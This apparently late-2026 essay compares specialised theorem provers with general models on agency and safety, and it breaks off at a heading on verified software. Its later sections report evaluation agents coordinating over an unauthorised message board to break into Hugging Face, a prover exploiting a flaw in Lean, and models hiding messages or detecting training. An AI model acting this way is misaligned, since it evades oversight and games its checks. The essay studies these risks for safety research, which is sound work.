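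Specialised provers have their clearest advantages in geometry. The first AlphaGeometry, which has a tiny language model, and HAGeo, which has none, can both run without access to a company's servers. Seed-Geometry solved Problem 2 of 2025 in two seconds, a time that is hard to beat for a model that has to write out its reasoning. However, a geometry engine is no longer necessary for a top score. Axiom Math does not consider one essential, and h1 proved the 2026 geometry problem without one.

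Outside geometry, small provers have lost most of their lead over general models. In July 2025, *Seed-Prover* reported solving 331 problems on PutnamBench, against 86 for the best previous system. On hard problems, Leanstral 1.5 now scores below DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model with open weights. Leanstral and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover are also openly available, so a university group can run them on its own machines, keep the same version for years and make millions of attempts without paying for each one, which is useful for routine lemmas.

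A specialised prover can still save money inside a larger system, as AlphaProof did on Problem 125. The general model had already broken that problem into small, precise statements, which AlphaProof could prove or sometimes disprove. Adding AlphaProof to the basic loop also made it more efficient on two of the six problems in the cost comparison, although the measured costs left out AlphaProof's own computing.

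General models that write Lean now share the certainty of formal proof. Formalisation can expose errors in proofs written in ordinary language. While formalising a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, part of the classification of the basic building blocks of finite groups, Axiom Math's engineers found counterexamples to a claim the proof relied on. Other proofs of the theorem were unaffected, and the company's mathematicians wrote a new proof, which AxiomProver formalised.

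Even so, a proof in Lean can be incomplete. Several of Axiom Math's research results are formal proofs that assume earlier theorems from the literature, so an error in one of those theorems could undermine the result. Mistranslation into formal language is also a risk for every kind of prover. H1 found a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about spheres, because the translation had left out a condition.

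## Which of these systems are agents

General models can now write Lean proofs too, so machine-checked proof is no longer a reason to prefer a specialised prover. The other reason is safety, and people who make that case often call these provers "non-agentic". Whether that label is accurate depends on the definition of "agent", and researchers use several.

### What counts as an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Hubert and colleagues describe such agents as optimising their behaviour through trial and error to achieve specified goals. The definition applies regardless of how much the actions matter, so it covers both a program that learns to balance a simulated pole and one that learns to trade shares.

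Papers about newer provers often use "agent" in a different sense. *AIProver* (2026), which presents a system for translating proofs into Lean, defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the software that carries out the actions the model proposes. The harness also determines which tools the model has, what it remembers between turns and when it stops. This definition doesn't require a reward, so any language model connected to a harness is an agent. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* similarly describes the strongest current systems for research mathematics as typically "agentic harnesses".

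Neither definition says much about danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, offer one for that purpose, based on three properties:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system and the scope of their effects. By this definition, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are.
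- Goal-directedness is a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others and to act so as to bring them about.
- Intelligence covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning.

Each property comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues call a system agentic if it has all three, and argue that only such a system could pose the dangers they worry about, such as escaping human control.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of these to recognise, but their examples help. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns each label's probability has no preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one label twice the weight of another. A language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed either. It can become so through training on human feedback or through scaffolding, which is software that writes a goal into the model's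 input and treats its output as the next action.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses autonomy, generality and intelligence instead. The table shows what makes a system "strong" in each, with Aguirre's examples. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, MuZero learned board games and video games without knowing the rules in advance, and o3 was an OpenAI reasoning model.

| Property | A system is strong if it | Strong | Not strong |
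|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carries out long tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world with little human oversight, or could easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Handles many tasks, including some it did not train for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

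Aguirre proposes safety rules that become stricter with each strong property, and sees the most acute risks in systems that have all three. The scheme doesn't list goals separately, but it does separate breadth from skill, which Bengio and colleagues combine under intelligence. This distinction is useful for provers because they are highly skilled in a narrow area. Aguirre cites AlphaGo, which plays Go, as an example of the least problematic kind of AI, which is capable but narrow and very controllable. Aguirre also describes Go, chess and poker programs as "narrow superhuman agents" in the same essay, so in Aguirre's usage a system can be an agent and still be a safe tool.

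Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combine the ratings into an "agentic profile" for each kind of system. Profiles suit provers better than a yes-or-no answer to whether they are agents, since one prover can have a lot of one property and almost none of another.

### A text predictor inside a search

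For Bengio and colleagues, having a goal means being able to choose between that goal and its opposite. A simple test of this would be to give a system a different goal and see whether it behaves differently.

AlphaGeometry's engine, DDAR, makes little use of the goal it is given. It derives the same facts about a figure whatever it has to prove, and the goal only determines when it can stop and which proof it extracts.

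The language model responds to a change of goal, because it receives the conclusion as input before it proposes a point. But it was trained only to predict how synthetic proofs continue, so a different conclusion only gives it a different text to continue. This makes it much like the language model that Bengio and colleagues say is not goal-directed. Seed-Geometry's model is even more clearly not goal-directed, because it never receives the goal, and changing the goal would not change its proposals.

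On a very strict reading, AlphaGeometry's model has a slight preference. Its second phase of training used only the 9% of examples that contain auxiliary points, so it is more likely to add points than if that phase had used the full set. This resembles the classifier with one label counted twice. But the preference affects only what kind of line the model writes next, and the model receives no information about whether its point led to a proof.

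Unlike the model alone, the complete system searches for one outcome, because Trinh and colleagues designed the loop around the model to keep adding points until the engine reaches the conclusion or the rounds run out. This loop is a simple form of the scaffolding that Bengio and colleagues describe. It requires no learning, since HAGeo runs a similar loop with random points. If retrying until something works is enough to make a program an agent, then a program that guesses passwords is an agent too. Bengio and colleagues can accept this because they treat agency as a matter of degree, and the degree here is very small.

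The loop also limits what the model can do. When Trinh and colleagues replaced AlphaGeometry's model with GPT-4, the system solved 15 of the 30 problems, one more than the engine alone. GPT-4 can write about almost anything, but in this loop its output could only add to the figure. A system's affordances therefore depend on the software around the model as well as the model.

The geometry prover InternGeometry, by contrast, is an agent by both the reinforcement-learning definition and the harness definition, because its language model directs its own search and was trained with reinforcement learning. Its developers also call it an agent.

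### AlphaProof and the chess program

AlphaProof is designed as an agent in the reinforcement-learning sense, with tactics as its actions and a reward that favours short proofs. But its training is closer to AlphaGeometry's than this suggests. Hubert and colleagues train the part of the network that suggests tactics by having it predict the next tactic in a proof, as a language model learns to predict the next word. The reward influences those suggestions indirectly, because the proofs it learns from are AlphaProof's own successful attempts.

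Training a network to predict successful proofs can produce goal-directed behaviour. As a made-up example, suppose AlphaProof encounters similar proof states 1,000 times and tries tactic A in 900 of them and tactic B in 100. A leads to a proof 1% of the time and B 50% of the time, so there are 9 successful proofs with A and 50 with B. A network that learns only to predict the text of the tactics in these 59 proofs will raise B's probability from 10% to about 85%, and so will favour the tactic that more often leads to a proof.

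AlphaGeometry's training proofs are all valid, like AlphaProof's, but a program generated them from random figures, so the model's own suggestions never affected which examples it saw. AlphaProof's suggestions do affect its training examples, which is a good reason to call its network goal-directed but not AlphaGeometry's.

In AlphaProof's search, finding a proof takes the place of winning at chess. If a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, so is AlphaProof. AlphaProof also clearly passes the test of changing the goal, because it can search for either a proof or a disproof of a statement, depending on which the matchmaker assigns.

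Someone could object that a proof is not an outcome in the world. When a chess program moves in a match, it changes a game that its opponent is also playing, and it cannot take the move back. AlphaProof's tactics change only a proof state, and it can always abandon one and try another. On this view, the tactics are steps in a calculation, and AlphaProof's only real action is to output the finished proof.

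The objection is partly right, but it is about affordances, meaning what a system is able to do. A chess program analysing a position has no opponent either, and it still looks for winning lines. AlphaProof similarly has a clear goal and almost no power to affect anything outside Lean. Even inside Lean, the software rejects tactics that rely on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof and stops tactics that run too long.

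AlphaProof's network also receives only the current proof state as text, with nothing about who is using it or why. Bengio and colleagues say that situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own place in the world, often develops in systems that have all three properties. AlphaProof has little information from which to develop it, although early training on public code and mathematical text may have given its network more knowledge than it can use.

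Bengio and colleagues add that a goal-directed system needs persistent state to keep track of its goal. AlphaProof's network has no memory of its previous suggestions, so the search tree keeps that state during an attempt. Test-time reinforcement learning makes state persist for longer, because it updates the network for days to prove one theorem. This is the closest AlphaProof comes to a long-term project, and the training on that theorem ends once it has a proof.

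### Provers built from general models

AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with Gemini, shows how easily the labels change. Tsoukalas and colleagues call the parts that run Gemini "subagents" and AlphaProof a tool. Thomas Hubert, who led the paper that calls AlphaProof an agent, also co-wrote the Nexus paper. Both descriptions are reasonable, because AlphaProof still chooses its own tactics but Gemini now decides which lemmas it should prove.

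Gemini has more freedom than AlphaProof, but the user controls how much. The user marks the parts of a Lean file that Gemini may edit, and a separate program checks that the theorem has not changed in an unsafe way. Users can also mark a value for the system to choose. In a problem about an optimisation algorithm, Tsoukalas and colleagues let the system choose the learning schedule, which controls the size of the algorithm's steps. The system found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, which is a better guarantee than the previous one.

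Other developers give general models much more access. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports tests on a collection of research problems in Lean. In one setting, a general model had to write a proof without any tools. In another, the same model could open files, run commands and check its work in Lean, but had no internet access. AlphaProof was tested on the same problems using only its tree search. The organisers also hid existing proofs of the problems, a precaution that matters much more for a system that can search through files.

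General models are also goal-directed in both ways that Bengio and colleagues describe. Their developers have usually trained them on human feedback to follow instructions, and the harness then gives them a theorem to prove. The harness can also keep them working on the proof for a long time. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini ends each failed session by writing notes on what it has learned into the Lean file, and the next session starts from that file. Tsoukalas and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 sessions per problem. The notes provide the persistent state that a goal requires, and they can contain plans in ordinary language, which AlphaProof's search tree cannot.

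The largest difference is in intelligence. A prover built from Gemini contains all of Gemini's knowledge, including what it has learned about computers and people, though proving a theorem requires little of it.

### Four designs compared

The table applies both schemes to four designs. The ratings are an interpretation of the definitions and do not come from Bengio and colleagues or Aguirre. The last column describes a general model that has access to the internet and other software and works on many kinds of task.

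| | Geometry engine with language model | AlphaProof | Prover built from general models | General autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bengio and colleagues** | | | | |
| Affordances | Very low: adds points to a figure | Very low: runs tactics in Lean | Low to moderate: edits files, sometimes runs commands | High |
| Goal-directedness | Low: comes from the search loop | High, for one theorem at a time | High, for one theorem at a time | High, for many kinds of goal |
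| Intelligence | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Broad |
| **Aguirre** | | | | |
| Autonomy | Weak | Weak | Disputable | Strong |
| Generality | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Intelligence | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| **Learns from reward** | No | Yes | Usually, when the general model is trained | Usually |

Some of AlphaProof's ratings are debatable. The table lists its autonomy as weak because its actions have no direct effect outside Lean and because Aguirre treats AlphaGo as a controllable tool. But AlphaProof can work for days without supervision, which might count as strong autonomy. Its generality is harder to judge. AlphaFold seems a better comparison than MuZero, which Aguirre counts as general, because MuZero learned many different games and AlphaProof only produces proofs in Lean. The case for calling AlphaProof general is that part of its search method comes from a version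 of MuZero and that it can learn from variants of a new problem.

Under Aguirre's definition, a system is strong in autonomy if it "can easily be made to perform" long or complex tasks that matter in the real world, so the autonomy of a prover built from general models depends on how easily it can be adapted. A model that is allowed to edit only part of a Lean file has little autonomy, but a developer could give the same model a web browser and a different instruction without retraining it. If that counts as an easy change, the prover is strong in all three of Aguirre's properties and belongs in the same risk tier as the general autonomous agent. AlphaProof, by contrast, would need a new network, or at least a great deal of new training, before it could use a web browser.

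"Non-agentic" is accurate for DDAR, Wu's method and a geometry language model that only proposes points. It also fairly describes AlphaGeometry as a whole, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the program has no goal. The search has a goal, but no part of the system learned to pursue it.

AlphaProof and InternGeometry are better described as narrow agents. Bengio and colleagues use the similar term "narrow agentic AIs" for systems with specialised knowledge, and suggest also limiting their actions to the same domain. Their examples include driving a car and operating a robot that helps discover drugs. AlphaProof fits this description, though it can affect the physical world far less than either example.

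Provers such as h1 and AlphaProof Nexus are also agents; only their task is narrow. Most of the limits on what they do come from the harness, and developers often change harnesses. In *AIProver*, each round of development adapts the harness to the current model and then trains the model further inside it.

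## Which risks narrow systems avoid and which remain

The safety argument for narrow provers is strongest for systems with limits built into the network and its interface, because developers can change a harness in an afternoon. The clearest cases are AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which handle only formal statements.

### The argument for narrow provers

Bengio and colleagues worry most about AI systems that deceive people, gather resources or stop anyone from switching them off. A system could do these things without malice because they are instrumental goals, meaning steps that help with almost any final goal. For example, a system can't achieve anything once someone has switched it off. The same reasoning seems to apply to AlphaProof, which has a goal and can't finish a proof after a shutdown.

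The reasoning fails because nothing in AlphaProof connects a shutdown with its choice of tactics. The proof state contains no information about the computer, its owners or their plans. The search also merges tactics that lead to the same proof state, so it can't select one of them for a side effect outside Lean. Deception would also require keeping track of what somebody else believes.

A system's output is another possible way for it to affect the world. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI system on an isolated computer can do this through its human operators. A chatbot, for example, might talk one of them into giving it internet access. With AlphaProof, the user chooses the statement and Lean checks the proof, so the user can learn that the statement is true without reading the proof. A prover with a hidden aim could withhold a proof, but it could get a false one accepted only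 if the checking software had a flaw.

More computing power adds little risk to a narrow system such as AlphaGeometry, which would just find more geometry proofs. But Bengio and colleagues expect the risks from general agents to grow with computing power, because it also improves dangerous skills such as hacking.

The argument has two weak points when applied to AlphaProof. A Lean file can contain code that reads other files or starts other programs while the file compiles, so the developers have to isolate the machine that runs Lean. The network's early training on public code may also have taught it more about computers than proving requires. The first AlphaGeometry avoids both problems because its language can only describe figures and its model was trained only on synthetic theorems.

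### Scientist AI: broad knowledge without a goal

A program that contains only geometry is safe partly because it can do almost nothing else. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, hopes to make a system with broad knowledge similarly safe through a design called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. He founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. LawZero's research page describes a plan to make the system highly intelligent while limiting its affordances (the actions available to it) and its goal-directedness. AlphaProof's affordances are also very limited, but it is strongly goal-directed and its knowledge is narrow.

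Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the system into three stages:

1. A program converts ordinary text into records of who said what. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proved statements enter the data as facts.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to explain these records. Given a question, it estimates how probable each answer is in the light of all the data.
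3. Ordinary code, the scaffold, decides whether to release the Predictor's answer.

In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) used a job interview to explain how text would be converted into records. An applicant says "I agree with you", perhaps only to get the job. A language model trained on the transcript learns to produce the same sentence in the same situation. Scientist AI would instead record that the applicant said it, which is true even if the applicant was lying. The Predictor would then estimate separately whether the applicant agreed, and might consider the wish for a job as an explanation. Bengio compares today's models to actors who imitate or please people, and Scientist AI to a psychologist who tries to understand them.

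Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm. If *p* is the probability of the harm with the answer released and *q* the probability with it withheld, the scaffold computes

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*q*/(1 − *q*))

and withholds the answer if the result reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the probability from one in a million to one in 100,000. The odds rise about tenfold, which gives 2.3 with natural logarithms, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. This part of the system does respond to consequences, but its designers write the rule openly and can audit it.

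The Predictor's training is meant to take no account of the consequences of its predictions. It fits the Predictor to a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after a prediction is published can affect the Predictor's score in the same round of training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues illustrate the aim with a number that moves one step up or down at random, where the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that favoured 10 would push the number up from below 10 and down from above. Their condition requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards 10 must come with an equal pull towards −10, and the predictor can't hold the number at 10. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and they acknowledge this gap. They apply the condition to the training process and don't expect every partly trained Predictor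 to satisfy it.

### How strong the guarantee is

The paper also proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It groups all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. Then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

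If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of training a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the strength of the safety argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot and wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

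They warn that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it does assume independence, and neural networks often make the same mistake in similar situations. A Predictor that wrongly approves one flattering reply may approve thousands for the same reason. If the mistakes always came together, the share would be 1%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

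Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof regardless of how the network produced it, so AlphaProof's developers can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about what the network learned in training. Scientist AI has no equivalent check for most questions about the world, and its guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

| | AlphaProof | Scientist AI's Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mathematics in Lean | Broad |
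| Goal | To prove or disprove one statement | None, if training works as intended |
| Output | Tactics | Probabilities |
| Learns from | Its own successful proofs and human ones | A fixed set of records |
| Check on the output | Lean | A guardrail that uses the Predictor's estimates |
| Status in December 2026 | Working since 2024 | First products planned for 2027 |

Forecasts raise a further problem because announcing one can affect whether it comes true. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the panic that ruins it, while a forecast that the bank is sound may keep it open. Either could come true, so somebody has to choose between them, and that choice affects the world. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that Scientist AI leaves the choice to the scaffold, and proposes a tie-breaking rule that removes this discretion. A theorem prover has no such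 choice to make, since announcing a proof doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

A prover could still work with Scientist AI by supplying proved statements, which Scientist AI would accept as facts. The Predictor could also use a proof sketch to estimate how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true, which Lean can't do.

### What LawZero has reported in 2026

LawZero's main technical result this year is the theoretical argument from July. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what the program that converts text into records must achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm. They leave testing it and finding efficient ways to approximate the ideal probabilities to future work.

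LawZero's research page also describes an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by switching off parts of that activity or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often answered perfectly. Some training methods cause the same kinds of disturbance, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training and behave differently then. The experiment supports LawZero's concern about current models, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

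In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. In September, Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and secure computing power in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. For now, the evidence for Scientist AI is a mathematical argument with untested assumptions, while narrow provers have a record of working as designed.

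### Misuse

A mathematical result can be dangerous even if the system that found it has no goals. Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. A fast way to find the prime factors of very large numbers, for instance, would break one widely used encryption method.

On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws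 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

The models were general-purpose, but a specialised prover that found the same weaknesses would have created the same danger, because an attacker could use the method whether or not the system that found it could also take actions such as sending email.

It is less clear how likely a specialised prover is to find such a method. AlphaProof needs a precise statement to work on, such as a claim that a certain procedure factors every number within a certain number of steps, so someone has to think of the procedure first. This would stop most amateurs, but not an intelligence agency with its own mathematicians. A general model could also suggest the statements, as Gemini does in AlphaProof Nexus.

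Narrowness removes one safeguard. A general model may detect that a user is trying to break encryption and refuse to help, whereas AlphaProof would receive only a lemma about whole numbers, with no information about its purpose. Openly available provers are even harder to supervise, because anyone can run them on a private machine.

Even so, the range of possible misuse is much smaller. Neither a geometry prover nor AlphaProof can write a fraudulent email or explain how to make a biological weapon. For mathematics that could still be misused, the most useful protections are controlling who sees the results and giving defenders time to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

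Scientist AI has no comparable limit on its subject matter. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument. In the 2025 talk, Bengio acknowledged that very intelligent machines could be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if people never lost control of them.

### Turning answers into actions

Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user asks it how to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A short program can replace the user and repeat the cycle thousands of times. The Predictor is unchanged, but the combined system pursues a goal using all of the Predictor's knowledge.

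The guardrail is the intended defence. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The paper also recommends independent verification and operational controls across the whole system. These measures help only while they remain in place, and Bengio has pointed out that anyone with a copy of an open model can delete the lines of code with the safety conditions. The theorem about dangerous Predictors does not extend to agents that people build around a Predictor.

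Repeatedly querying AlphaGeometry from another program achieves very little, because its own search already queries the model for points to add to a figure. Its language also can't express questions outside geometry, such as which company to hack.

AlphaProof could be used for planning, because a planning problem can be written as a theorem. Suppose a user describes a warehouse in Lean as a list of positions and permitted moves, and asks for a proof that some sequence of moves takes a robot from the door to a certain shelf. A proof that names the sequence also gives the robot a route. A program could send the moves to the robot, update the description and request another proof.

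The proof would often be the easiest part. Somebody would also have to describe the relevant part of the world accurately in Lean, keep the description up to date and carry out the plan. A general model with the right tools might do all of this, but that model would already be the agent, with AlphaProof as one of its tools. Outside areas such as cryptography, most harmful plans don't depend on a difficult theorem, so adding AlphaProof would probably increase the danger only slightly.

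### Collusion

AI systems are much harder to monitor if they work together against the people in charge of them. In the September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that reward-seeking agents have a reason to communicate and cooperate whenever their goals overlap.

The searches in AlphaGeometry 2 have the same goal and exchange information, so in a sense they already cooperate. But their shared database accepts only facts that DDAR has derived about the original figure. A model could in theory hide a message in its choice of points, because that choice affects which facts reach the database. However, nothing in training would reward the models for hiding or reading such messages. Reward training is more likely to encourage cooperation between narrow agents such as AlphaProof, but the language they use would let them plan hardly anything together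 except a proof.

Provers built from general models can pass on much more information. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini leaves notes in ordinary language for later sessions, and these could contain almost anything. Developers could reduce the risk by passing on only lemmas that Lean has checked, but later sessions would then lose useful advice about failed approaches.

Collusion between a monitor and the system it watches would be especially serious. Bengio argues that a prison guard must not be deceptive, even if the prisoner is, and wants Scientist AI to be the guard. The safety argument for Scientist AI covers only a single Predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave groups of interacting Predictors to future work, but they give the Predictor no memory between questions, which makes long-term cooperation harder. Lean's kernel is a safer monitor within its small domain because it is a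 fixed program that doesn't learn. Another system might exploit a bug in the kernel but could never get it to collude.

### Rewards and checkers

Reward training can also teach a system to satisfy its checker without doing the task, as it apparently taught DeepSeek's small prover to use a flaw in Lean. Bengio and colleagues cite a result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that a system able to take control of its reward mechanism would get the most reward by doing so and protecting itself from interference.

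The risk that a system will tamper with its reward depends largely on what the system can reach. A closed prover can affect its reward only through Lean and the software around it, so the worst likely result is a false proof that passes the check. Developers can then fix the bug and recheck all the old proofs. An agent with internet access may be able to attack the computer that runs its scoring software.

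Scientist AI's designers try to remove the incentive itself by not rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. AlphaGeometry's language models also learn without such a reward. AlphaProof, however, learns from its successes, so its safety depends more on how well its developers have isolated Lean.

### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and a Redwood Research contractor investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation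 of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and pursued shared goals they could not have achieved separately.

This was very close to what Bengio and colleagues had warned about. The agents had broad knowledge and powerful tools, and they pursued goals that nobody had given them. In a blog post, Bengio attributes such incidents to two kinds of training working together. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for correct answers, for completing tasks in the outside world and for pleasing human raters. AlphaProof shares only the reward for correct answers, and it trained on code and mathematics instead of the full range of human writing. If Bengio's explanation is right, AlphaProof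 should be much less likely to behave like the OpenAI agents. But Bengio presents it as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on provers.

No narrow prover is known to have done anything similar, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. AlphaProof made millions of proof attempts in training without attacking another computer, but it had no means of doing so, and even a hostile system would have produced the same record. Closed provers also have far fewer users than general agents, and few investigators examine them for this kind of behaviour. The case of DeepSeek's prover, which did have a loophole within reach, suggests that the good record of narrow provers may owe more to a lack of opportunity than to anything in their training.

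The OpenAI agents also had more knowledge, more tools and different training than a prover, and their task was itself about hacking, so a comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference. To measure how much safety comes from limiting a system's actions, a better experiment would give the same general model the same theorems and rewards in two settings, one where it can only edit a Lean proof and one where it has a whole computer and a network. To measure how much comes from limiting a system's knowledge, another experiment would give a narrow prover and a general model identical access to a computer with a flaw planted in the scoring software.

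## Whether non-agentic designs can keep up and spread to other fields

A narrow prover's safety is of limited use if the design works only in mathematics, or if general agents do the same work so much better that nobody chooses anything else.

### What the method needs

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof relied on three conditions that mathematics meets unusually well:

- An exact language gives every problem one definite meaning.
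- A fast and trustworthy checker makes wrong guesses cheap.
- A program can generate practice problems without limit.

Ju and Dong explain that systems like AlphaGeometry are hard to transfer to other fields because they need a symbolic engine for each field and large amounts of synthetic data. They see a similar limit in AlphaEvolve, which can improve a construction only if a program can score it.

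| Field | Exact language | Fast, trustworthy checker | Unlimited problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad inequalities | Yes | Yes | Yes, in restricted forms |
| Verified software | Yes, once someone has written a specification | Yes | Partly |
| Medicine | For molecules, but not for health | No | No |

### Olympiad inequalities

Olympiad inequality problems require a proof that one expression is never larger than another, for example that *ab* + *bc* + *ca* ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*². *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (Wei, Sun and Wang, 2024) describes AIPS, a system modelled partly on AlphaGeometry. Its engine combines six well-known theorems with dozens of rules for rearranging expressions. Starting from random expressions, it generated 191,643 inequalities in eight hours on 32 processors, and a major city's 2024 olympiad used one of them.

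The AIPS engine can't list every consequence of a problem, the way DDAR does in geometry, because an inequality has infinitely many. For example, terms can be added to both sides indefinitely. A neural network therefore guides every step by estimating how hard each new inequality would be to prove, and the search continues with the most promising one. AIPS trained the network by attempting about 1,000 synthetic problems, from easy to hard, and recording which steps ended up in proofs.

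The engine had 90 minutes for each of 20 olympiad problems. It solved 4 by blind search, 7 with a simple rule that prefers less deeply nested expressions, and 10 with the trained network. Learning clearly beat blind search but solved only three more problems than the hand-written rule, a modest gain much like the one in geometry.

*Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes LIPS, a system that divides the work differently. It uses two kinds of step. One replaces part of an expression with a bound from a known theorem. There are finitely many ways to do this, so a program tries them all. Many of the bounds are too loose to help: to prove that 3 is less than 5, it is useful to know that 3 is less than 4, but not that 3 is less than 7. In one problem, the program found 162 ways to apply the theorem *u*² + *v*² ≥ 2*uv*, and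 only six left a statement that was still true. The other kind of step rewrites an expression in an equivalent form. There are infinitely many ways to do this, so GPT-4o, a general model, suggests which to try.

LIPS, which uses GPT-4o with no extra training for the task, proved 56 of 61 olympiad inequalities with a 90-minute limit. The best earlier method proved 41. Lean checks the proofs LIPS produces. So by early 2025, a general model with good symbolic tools could work without a specially trained network, even in a field that meets all three conditions.

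Specialised training still helps with larger problems. Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, present NSPI, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example,

2*x*² + 2*xy* − 3*x* + *y*² + 9/4 = (*x* + *y*)² + (*x* − 3/2)²,

and a square is never negative. Finding the squares is hard, but multiplying them out is easy, so a program can make examples backwards, as AlphaGeometry's does. Zuo and colleagues trained a language model on over a million of them, followed by reinforcement learning on the harder ones.

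The model's answer only has to be close, because an exact program then adjusts the numbers, turns the decimals into fractions and passes the result to Lean. For example, if the model gave (*x* − 1.49)² as the last square above, the constant term would be 2.2201 instead of 2.25, and the program would adjust it. The reward is also larger for closer answers, so the model can learn from failed attempts, whereas a Lean proof only passes or fails.

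NSPI handles polynomials with up to ten variables, while AIPS was built for three or four. For a polynomial of degree four, going from three variables to ten increases the table of unknown coefficients from 55 separate entries to 2,211. On 522 problems, NSPI did better than both purely symbolic methods and other systems that use language models. But its method cannot produce a proof for polynomials that are never negative yet aren't sums of squares, such as *x*⁴*y*² + *x*²*y*⁴ − 3*x*²*y*² + 1.

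### Verified software

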